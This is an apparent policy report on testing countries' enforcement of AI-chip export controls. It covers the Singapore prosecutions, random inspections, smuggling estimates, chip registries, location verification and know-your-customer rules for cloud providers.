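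The case has grown slowly. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, and in April 2026 they charged a fourth person, the finance chief of the Aperia group of companies. On 1 July 2026 the police announced charges against three Aperia companies and one other firm (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). They also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Five days later Aperia's chief executive received nine more charges, bringing his total to 11 (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). On 13 November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, an officer of two companies that had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. By then five people and six companies faced charges, according to AsiaOne, which reported no verdict against any of them.

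Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's executives lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Fraud charges like these can be brought whether or not the goods are export-controlled, so an exporting government that counts only cases under export-control statutes would wrongly give Singapore no credit for this one. The case also required the suppliers to have asked who the end user was. Exporting governments can therefore help foreign authorities prosecute such fraud by requiring their companies to ask this question and keep the answers.

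The test should allow for how long prosecutions take. In Singapore, prosecutors were still adding defendants twenty-one months after the first charges, so a two-year review that accepted only convictions would have failed the country in the middle of a serious investigation. The test should give partial credit for charges and frozen assets and withhold the rest until the courts decide. The possible penalties look heavy enough to matter. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both, so the fifth defendant's fines alone could reach S$20.5 million.

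Detection is the weak point in Singapore's record. Singapore scores 166 of 200 for monitoring and detection on the index, above the United States, yet this investigation started with a stranger's tip rather than a discovery by customs. One case cannot show how often customs officers catch such shipments, but it is a good reason to ask Singapore for a list of the ones they caught.

### Whose law a country has to enforce

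Some governments will object that enforcing US export controls is not their job. The United States decides for its own reasons which Chinese companies may have Nvidia chips, and no principle of international trade obliges Singapore or Malaysia to police that decision. The objection has force, because a trading state that enforced every partner's export bans would soon face conflicting bans and would turn away investors who had broken none of its own laws.

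In two statements worded with this in mind, Singapore's government has promised to act under its own laws without accepting a duty to enforce American law. Tan said in February 2025 that the government would investigate companies that used deception to evade export controls they were subject to, and would act "in accordance with Singapore laws". AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) quotes a statement two ministries made after the American rule of November 2026. The ministries said that Singapore does "not condone" companies using their association with it to violate other countries' laws, including export controls, and promised action against those who flout Singapore's laws.

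A promotion test can ask a country to have domestic laws against false end-user statements and unlicensed re-export, to apply them, and to answer requests for help. The Aperia prosecutions meet much of that standard, although none of the charges were brought under American law. Promotion is voluntary, so a government that finds the terms intrusive can keep its current status.

This reply is incomplete, because fraud law applies only when someone is deceived. A company that tells its supplier the truth, or buys from a local reseller who never asks, can send the chips to China without deceiving anyone, and then only a permit rule will stop it. Malaysia has such a rule, but it applies to chips "of US origin", which makes it look as if Malaysia is enforcing American law. A rule covering all chips above a certain performance, regardless of origin, would be easier to defend in parliament as the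 country's own policy. But Malaysia would then also have to require permits for exports of Chinese-made chips, which it may not want to do.

A candidate will not accept every condition. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade, but would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there. These positions are compatible because stopping unlicensed re-exports does not require keeping Chinese investors out. An exporter that wants fewer Chinese investors there should make that a political demand separate from the enforcement test.

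The exporting government also has to cooperate with the candidate. Singapore's investigators sought information about Super Micro, an American company, and Malaysia wants a list of American companies' customers. If the exporting government withholds such information, it should not mark the candidate down for slow investigations.

### Consent to end-use checks

Letting foreign officials inspect a data center is a more intrusive commitment than passing a law, and harder to fake. Inspection access is also the easiest commitment to confirm, because the exporting government knows which visits it requested and what happened. The candidate should submit a standing agreement covering who may visit, how much notice they must give, whether they may read serial numbers, and whether free-trade zones and state-owned sites are open to them. The notice period matters a great deal because a smuggler with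 six weeks' warning can borrow servers to fill an empty rack.

The log should show how many requests for visits the government granted and how many days each took. A perfect record means little if the exporting country asked for only two visits in three years, perhaps because it was short of inspectors.

Some governments will not admit foreign inspectors but will carry out inspections themselves. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that denies wrongdoing, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without the expected chips, suggesting that nobody had ever installed the chips there. A raid is in some ways better than a visit, since local police can force entry and a visiting American official cannot. The exporter has to trust the police's account, so the local government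 should let one of the exporter's officers watch. Indonesia did what an exporter would most want a partner to do, even though it ranks 90th on the index and has by far the lowest legislation score in the table above.

Governments can also check before anything ships. Albright and colleagues report that when a German company applies to export nuclear-related goods to the UAE, Germany's licensing agency has its Emirati counterpart review the buyer's end-user declaration. Under the same arrangement for AI chips, the recipient's officials would have to vouch for each large buyer by name. If the servers later disappeared, the exporter could ask the agency that approved the buyer what it had checked.

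## Reading a country's diversion record

An exporter that has tested a country's enforcement will still want to know how many chips leak out of it. Ranking countries by their number of known diversion cases can put them in the wrong order.

Suppose two countries each import 10,000 controlled chips. In country A, smugglers divert 100 chips and the authorities catch 20 percent of them, so A reports 20. In country B, smugglers divert 1,000 and the authorities catch 1 percent, so B reports 10. B has ten times as many diverted chips as A but reports half as many. If promotion depended on these reports, the easiest way for A to improve its record would be to stop looking for diverted chips.

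An exporter could correct each count by dividing it by the detection rate, but that rate is unknown. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling to China by the research group Epoch AI, assumes that about 25 percent of diverted chips have been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. By the end of 2025, public allegations covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. A detection rate of 80 percent would imply that about 375,000 were diverted, and a rate of 10 percent would imply about 3 million, before any discount for allegations that prove false. The correction would be little better than a guess for a single country with two or three known cases.

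### What random checks can show

Random inspections avoid this problem because the inspector picks a server without knowing whether it is missing.

Suppose 1 percent of a country's servers are missing. A server picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being in place, so the chance that 300 such servers are all in place is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors who check 300 servers at random therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This is true whether the country has 10,000 servers or 100,000.

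A clean result from a small sample is much weaker evidence. If inspectors check 30 servers and find them all, the missing share could still be as high as 9.5 percent, because at that level they would find all 30 one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of checks approximates this upper limit, giving 10 percent for 30 checks and 1 percent for 300.

The arithmetic works only if inspectors draw servers at random from a complete list. Counting 60 servers at each of five data centers would also cover 300 and be cheaper, but it is more likely to miss losses because servers tend to go missing together. If all the losses are at one of a hundred sites, five random site visits have only a 5 percent chance of including it.

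Inspectors also need to read serial numbers and make repeat visits. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes a reported case in which about 2,400 H100s spent some weeks in a Malaysian data center before going on to China. An inspector could have seen them there, so a server that passed last year should stay in this year's draw. Some servers will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a move between buildings, so the owner should get a few days to produce the machine or the paperwork.

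### Estimates of the total

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and calculates the spread of results.

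Their model has two routes. In the first, small sellers bring in chips through shell companies. The model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40 to 99 percent of them. The researchers gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route operates, a 20 percent chance that both do, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

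The number of sellers comes from press investigations and the researchers' own searches of Chinese marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. The figures for the cloud fronts are mostly assumptions. Such estimates can also change greatly. In a paper published by CNAS (2023), the same researchers thought that hundreds of chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. They put the median for 2024 at 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort, but less than two years later their median for that year was 11 times higher.

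Epoch AI made two estimates in April 2026 and blended them. One used allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The other used reports about sellers inside China and gave 700,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had already extended the CNAS model to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions to H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

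| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers from CNAS, and all of them rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is nearly six times the January 2025 allocation for an ordinary middle-group country, and the median would be about a third of all China's AI compute.

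An exporter can't use these figures to grade any country, because they are estimates of the total that reached China and aren't broken down by the countries the chips passed through.

### What American prosecutions add

Criminal cases identify routes and companies. According to the Department of Justice (2026), prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants by November 2026 in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

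The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of hardware went to a front company that was sending servers on to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million of that hardware in China. Most other cases are far smaller. The Hao Global case, which included a plea deal, involved 1,776 H100s.

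Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000, and Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company whose Indonesian office was raided by police, accounts for another 111,000. One new indictment or acquittal could therefore greatly change a country's apparent record.

Cases also surface late. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. The number of cases also depends on where American investigators look. Grunewald and Fist report that, as of 2025, BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. A country there may have no American cases against it because no officer has visited.

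### The Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing activity it considered suspicious. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check there with Singaporean police. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. It has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* on Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows official investigations.

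The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China rests largely on a gap between two counts. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 percent, unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, or they may be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

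With 37 percent of the imported processors missing, a check of ten chosen at random from the import list would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Diversion on the alleged scale is therefore easy to detect for anyone with the import list and permission to inspect the processors.

The seller's assurances are weak evidence of whether chips were diverted. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote to two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Hanson (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that Huang's statement for a Senate hearing two days later said only that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang said at the hearing he did believe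 smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that, according to the Republican majority on one of the House committees, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

It is still unclear what American officials told Nvidia, and members of Congress from both parties are asking. Nvidia says it was never notified by formal letter that sales to Megaspeed needed a license. Singapore's police knew of the suspicion by June 2025, when they joined the end-use check, so reviewers should judge Singapore on what it has done since then.

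This case is hard to score fairly because the company is based in Singapore, the reported shortfall is in Malaysian data centers, and police searched an office in Indonesia. Counting the missing chips against all three countries would count them three times. A better rule would count each chip against the country where it was last recorded, and only after the owner has had time to explain its absence. Singapore should also get credit for joining the end-use check. Until prosecutors bring charges or close the case, the record should list it as an open question about a number of chips.

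### How a country could gain by losing chips

The allocations in the January 2025 rule could have rewarded diversion. BIS left it unclear whether the allocations limited the chips installed in a country or the chips BIS licensed for it. If they limited installed chips, a chip smuggled out or resold abroad would stop counting toward the limit, making room for a replacement.

A country at its limit of 50,000 H100s could lose 5,000 a year for three years and replace them each time. It would then have bought 65,000 chips and still be at its limit, while unknown parties held the missing 15,000. A neighbor that lost none could have bought only 50,000.

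Counting licensed chips removes that reward but penalizes a country for chips it scraps or lawfully resells. The regime can avoid this penalty by keeping every chip on the country's account until the owner proves what happened to it. A licensed re-export moves the chip to the new country's account, and proof of destruction removes it. A lost chip stays on the account permanently, so a country that loses chips has less room for new ones.

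### Chip registries

Keeping such an account requires a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Grunewald and Fist drafted a registry rule that they think BIS could adopt under its existing powers and budget. An owner would have to notify BIS if more than 100 controlled items changed location or ownership within three months and the changes involved a foreign place or company. The owner would have until the end of the following month to report the serial numbers, the new owner, the new address and whether any item was lost.

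A registry would give inspectors the complete list they need for random sampling. It would also fill the gap that Malaysia's trade minister complained about, if BIS shared the entries. The 100-item threshold looks too high, though, because an item can be a whole server, and 100 servers may hold 800 chips.

The registry helps even though smugglers won't report honestly, because the last honest owner will have reported the sale, and the buyer must then produce the chips or explain where they went. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a think-tank report, proposes certified distributors, approved shippers and digital waybills to tighten control over the first steps of the chips' journey.

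### What a timing check proves

Location verification lets a chip's owner prove remotely roughly where the chip is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore allows a distance of at most 150 kilometers. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers of the server, and it is probably within 500, because light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland.

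The check can't tell one building from another, and it is less useful near a border. It can't reliably tell Singapore from southern Malaysia, for example. A chip in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometers from China, would have to answer a local landmark in under a millisecond to prove which side of the border it was on, and ordinary network delays alone could take that long.

A fast reply to a location check is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has extracted its key, because a cheat can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. No reply proves even less, since the chip could be broken, switched off, in storage or diverted to Shenzhen. The check also doesn't detect remote access, so a customer in Beijing may be using a chip that replies promptly from Johor.

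Grunewald and Fist say chip designers could add the feature to existing chips through a firmware update, without accessing the owner's other data. They suggest asking buyers to verify each chip within a month of shipment and regularly after that. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports tracking, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, but he has nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

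### The Chip Security Act

Foster's remark concerned the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make some form of verification compulsory. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative history on wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act* page. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad.

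Commerce could accept on-site audits or company attestations as that mechanism instead of a timing check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is right, because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, addresses another common worry by quoting a clause that says the bill does not require kill switches, which disable a chip, or geofencing, which restricts where it works.

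The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defense bill. Negotiations were continuing in November. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

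The exporter could make timing checks a condition of better access without waiting for Congress. A country seeking promotion could ask its data centers to volunteer for the checks.

### A score that rewards looking

An exporter with a chip registry can use the share of chips accounted for instead of the number of known diversion cases. A chip is accounted for if an inspector finds it, if it recently passed a timing check, or if documents prove that it was lawfully exported or destroyed.

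The score should be the lowest share consistent with the evidence at the same 95 percent standard as before. A country that allows few checks then gets a low score even when every check is clean.

| Servers checked at random | Unexplained gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 90.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 300 | 30 | about 87% |

The last two rows show what an inspector would expect to find in countries A and B, which lost 1 percent and 10 percent of their chips. Country A now ranks well above country B, although its police reported twice as many cases. It also ranks above a country where 30 checks found no diversion.

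Timing checks would make the inspections cheaper. If 95 percent of a country's chips respond from the right area, the score can't fall below 95 percent, and inspectors can spend their time on the chips that don't respond.

Governments also need a reason to report losses that nobody else has noticed. If the government or the owner reports a chip missing before an inspector or a foreign tip reveals it, and the police open an investigation, the chip should not count as an unexplained gap. Suppose inspectors check 300 servers and find five absent, three of which the government had already reported. The score is 97.9 percent with two unexplained gaps, but would be 96.5 percent if all five counted. The three reported servers permanently count toward the country's allocation, so reporting a loss does not entitle the country to a replacement.

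The credit needs a limit, perhaps 2 percent of the country's chips a year. Otherwise, officials involved in the smuggling could report every stolen chip and preserve their country's perfect score.

Because the score depends on the number of checks, an exporter with too few inspectors could keep a country from being promoted by not carrying them out. A candidate should therefore have the right to request a full sample of 300 checks. If the exporter hasn't completed the sample within, say, six months, it should have to accept one carried out by inspectors whom both governments trust.

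## Testing whether cloud providers know their customers

A country can account for every chip it has imported and still supply computing power to companies barred from buying those chips, because the companies can rent them. Suppose inspectors visit a data center in Johor and find all 10,000 of its H100s in their racks. If a company from Shenzhen has leased the whole site through a subsidiary in Singapore, its engineers can log in from China and finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten months, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of full speed. Neither random inspections nor timing checks would show anything wrong, because no chip is missing.

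The cloud provider is best placed to notice a suspicious customer because it signs the contract, sends the bills and knows how many chips each customer uses. A promotion test has to establish whether a country's providers carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and whether anyone in government makes them do so.

### What a provider has to do

The information cloud providers ordinarily collect falls well short of identifying a customer. When BIS consulted the industry in 2021, commenters said that providers collected no standard set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, according to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Those details are enough for billing, but to identify a company, a provider also needs its registration number, its address and proof that the person signing is authorized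 to act for it.

The provider then has to trace who owns the customer. US chip rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, even if the company operates elsewhere, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. For example, a customer in Singapore might be 60 percent owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which is 70 percent owned by a firm in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen firm is the ultimate parent because it controls the holding company, which controls the customer, even though multiplying the two shares gives it only a 42 percent stake. Providers should trace control through each level of ownership and ask for shareholder agreements as well as share registers, because an owner with a small stake may still appoint the directors.

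Tracing ownership won't catch a front company that really is Singaporean-owned but passes its access on to someone in China. The provider has to ask what the customer does and whether it plans to resell. A two-year-old trading company with four employees, for example, has no obvious use for 500 H100s.

Checks this thorough would be excessive for a student renting one chip for an afternoon, so they should apply only above a threshold. That threshold should be well below the amount that a barred customer may rent. If that limit is 12 million TPP, as in the current US rule, deeper checks could start at a tenth of it, which is 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s. A barred customer would then need at least ten lightly checked accounts to reach the limit. At $2 an hour per chip, for example, renting 76 H100s all year costs about $1.3 million, so a few thousand dollars of checking would add little.

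Providers can look for split accounts without opening anybody's files. Accounts that share a bank account, an administrator or a login address probably belong together, and so do clusters that exchange a lot of traffic. The provider should count them together as one customer.

The provider should also keep records of what it asked and decided. Five years seems reasonable, given that Singapore's prosecutors were still bringing charges in November 2026 over server orders that allegedly began in November 2023. If the provider can't identify a large customer's parent company, it should refuse the customer and report the refusal to the authorities. Without that report, the customer will simply try another provider.

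### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made part of this duty a condition of exporting chips. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipments. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, an arms-embargoed country or Macau. This threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. BIS will review applications case by case.

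The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is good advice for the operators, but one with three unconnected sites could apparently rent a Chinese company 700 H100s at each, or 2,100 in all, without a license. A country writing its own version of the rule should add up each parent company's rentals across all of a provider's sites. It should also specify whether to combine the rentals of unrelated barred customers, since two of them might each use 500 H100s in the same data center.

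Under US export rules, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a supplier has deliberately avoided the facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS also requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the countries concerned owns or controls them, even indirectly, so they must look for minority stakes as well as parent companies.

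A company is responsible for what it knows at the time of each transaction. Suppose a supplier ships chips in March to a data center whose customers are all Malaysian, and in June the data center signs up a large Chinese customer. The supplier has done nothing wrong, but the data center must get a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand. This requirement covers changes after delivery, but compliance then depends on a foreign company that American officials rarely visit.

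Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS requires the license itself by that date, not just an application, so a data center that applied promptly could still miss the deadline if officials were slow. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which is fair given the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing. Whatever its legal merits, the deadline is useful to an assessor because data centers have to work out which of their customers have Chinese parent companies in order to meet it, and a candidate government could collect the answers.

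BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it judged that they don't pose the same security threat. This exemption requires a provider to know what its customer is doing as well as who it is. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word or monitor its workloads, and monitoring is much more intrusive than checking a share register. A candidate that wants a simple and verifiable rule should leave this exemption out, or at least require a license above some higher limit.

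### Earlier attempts

Proposals to make cloud providers check their customers predate the rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government ensure providers keep records on customers above a compute threshold and report those that pose a high risk. Egan and Heim were concerned with dangerous AI development in general, so a customer's size mattered as much as its nationality. They also wanted officials to design the scheme with industry and seek matching rules in other countries.

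The proposed threshold was to be "dynamic", which is better than a fixed 12 million TPP, but which way it should move depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch only the leading developers, the threshold should rise as their training runs grow. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, it should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

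The US government never adopted the scheme as a whole, but it soon proposed something similar. In an executive order on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreigners used American cloud services to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. BIS combined this order with an older one on customer identification in a draft rule published on 29 January 2024.

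BIS was mainly worried about hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. Under the draft, American companies that rent out servers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, since a reseller that keeps no records can hide who its users are. A provider could have won an exemption by showing the Secretary of Commerce that it followed good security practices. The Secretary could also have restricted accounts for a whole country if a significant number of people there used American cloud services for malicious activity, or resold them to people who did.

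A promotion regime could apply the same exemption to countries. If a country's KYC law is good enough, the exporting government could accept checks by that country's regulator in place of separate American paperwork. The draft had a large gap because it covered only American providers and their resellers. A Malaysian-owned data center full of Nvidia chips would not have had to verify its customers.

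The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training runs and for the duty on foreign resellers. The basic identification requirement rested on a separate order that Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, in January 2021. In November 2026 BIS regulated the chips instead of the accounts.

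The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would extend export-control law from shipping controlled items to using them over a network. The November rule doesn't depend on that power, because BIS still licenses the export or transfer of a physical chip. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The bill would give BIS clearer authority to control cloud rentals themselves.

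### What the government has to supply

American officials can cut off a data center's supply of new chips, but they can't go there and demand its customer files without the host government's permission. The candidate state therefore needs its own know-your-customer (KYC) law. It should cover everyone who rents out AI chips in the country, including resellers and state-owned companies. A workable boundary is whether the customer decides what the chips run, which would include someone who leases servers but not someone who pays to use a finished chatbot.

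A supervisor has to enforce the law, and a small one could probably manage it. Under the January 2025 rule, a country's ordinary allocation is 50,000 H100s. With that many chips, at most 65 customers could each be renting more than 12 million TPP at any one time, and at most 658 could each be renting more than 1.2 million. The real figures would be lower, since small customers and the chips' owners use some of the capacity. A team of ten could read every large customer's file each year, which no bank supervisor could do.

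Providers also need ownership records they can trust. The government can require domestic companies to register their real owners and can check the entries against tax or bank records. The law should give cloud providers access to the register, since they may not be able to search it otherwise. In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down general public access to such registers on privacy grounds. The register won't cover foreign parent companies, such as one in the Cayman Islands, so a customer with such a parent should have to prove who owns it before it gets a large cluster.

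Penalties have to be large compared with what a provider earns from renting out its chips. At $2 an hour each, 760 H100s bring in about $13 million a year, so a provider might treat a $500,000 fine as a cost of doing business. A ban on receiving new AI chips would deter it more.

### What an assessor can inspect

An assessor can learn most of what matters without seeing any customer's models, data or code.

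| Question | Evidence | What the assessor sees of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider know who uses its chips? | Installed TPP set against contracts, own use and idle chips | Totals only |
| Did staff trace the owners? | A random sample of large customers' files | Names and ownership documents |
| Do they look for linked accounts? | The log of alerts and how staff resolved them | Account numbers |
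| Do they turn anyone away? | Refusals, matched with the supervisor's copies | Names of rejected applicants |
| Do the checks work? | Test applications from invented companies | Nothing |

The first comparison resembles the chip account used to detect diversion. If a provider has 10,000 H100s, uses 600 itself, leaves 400 idle and has identified the parent companies of customers renting 8,500, it must explain the other 500. Electricity bills provide a rough check on whether the 400 chips are idle.

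Test applications are the hardest evidence to fake. The supervisor sets up companies with concealed Chinese parent companies, and each one tries to rent a large cluster while the exporter's officials watch. Some should hide their ownership crudely and others well. The test ends before anyone gets access to a chip.

Requiring a perfect result would be unfair, because a good enough disguise will sometimes fool a careful provider. If the test uses 30 disguised applicants and the pass mark is 27 refusals, a country whose providers refuse 95 percent of such applicants has a 94 percent chance of passing, while one whose providers refuse 70 percent has about a 1 percent chance. The supervisor should spread the applications across providers. It should also include some honest applicants, because otherwise a provider could pass by refusing every unfamiliar applicant.

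### Objections

i2Coalition (2024), an internet infrastructure trade group, objected to the 2024 draft, warning that it would harm many companies and users around the world who value the privacy and security of their personal and commercial information. A store of identity documents is a target for thieves, and a government could use it to find out which dissident group rents which server. Both dangers are much smaller when the duty to hand over ownership documents starts at 76 H100s, because the customers above that line are nearly all companies or large institutions. The supervisor should be independent of the security services, and the law should bar it from asking for customers' content.

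Data-protection law is a separate problem. Commenters in 2021 raised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and BIS replied that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. That answer was too simple for providers in Europe. The regulation protects individuals, so it doesn't cover most facts about a company, but it does cover the names of directors and owners. A provider may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member-state law, so an American rule alone doesn't qualify. This is another reason for the candidate to pass its own KYC law and to send the exporting government totals and test results instead of customer files.

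ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington technology think tank, supported the draft's goal but predicted that its measures would be ineffective. Some commenters had already argued in 2021 that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. They were probably right about hackers, who need only a few cheap servers for a few days. A company training a large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips for months, and it leaves a trail of contracts, bank transfers and support calls. It can still hide its parent company, but it has to keep doing so while dealing with its supplier every week.

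Splitting purchases across providers is a more serious problem. A customer that rents 500 H100s from each of four companies has 2,000, but each provider sees only a customer well under the limit. The remedy is for providers to report every customer above 1.2 million TPP to the supervisor, which adds up the rentals by parent company. This works within one country, but if the four providers are in four countries, no supervisor will see the customer's total until the supervisors exchange lists.

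Providers also fear losing business to competitors that ask fewer questions. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had a similar concern in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They supported customer identification but advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies had agreed to complementary rules. The November 2026 rule has weakened the objection, because a Chinese company that leaves an American provider for a Malaysian one with Nvidia chips now meets the same threshold. The company can still go to a provider that uses Chinese chips, and data centers built for Chinese tenants will lose money. Governments have to weigh that loss against the chips that promotion would bring, and some may reasonably decide not to seek promotion.

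### A model criterion

The country's law requires everyone who rents out AI chips there to identify each customer. Before supplying a customer with more than 1.2 million TPP, a provider must also trace the customer's ultimate parent and report the customer to a national supervisor. If the provider cannot establish the parent, it must refuse the customer. The supervisor adds up each parent's rentals across all providers and blocks any barred parent from exceeding 12 million TPP without a license. Over the past 12 months, providers have explained the use of at least 95 percent of their installed TPP and refused at least 27 of 30 test applications from disguised barred customers.

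## Testing data-center security

Even if a cloud provider knows all of its customers, its data centers hold chips, model weights and customers' work that could be stolen, and each needs different protection.

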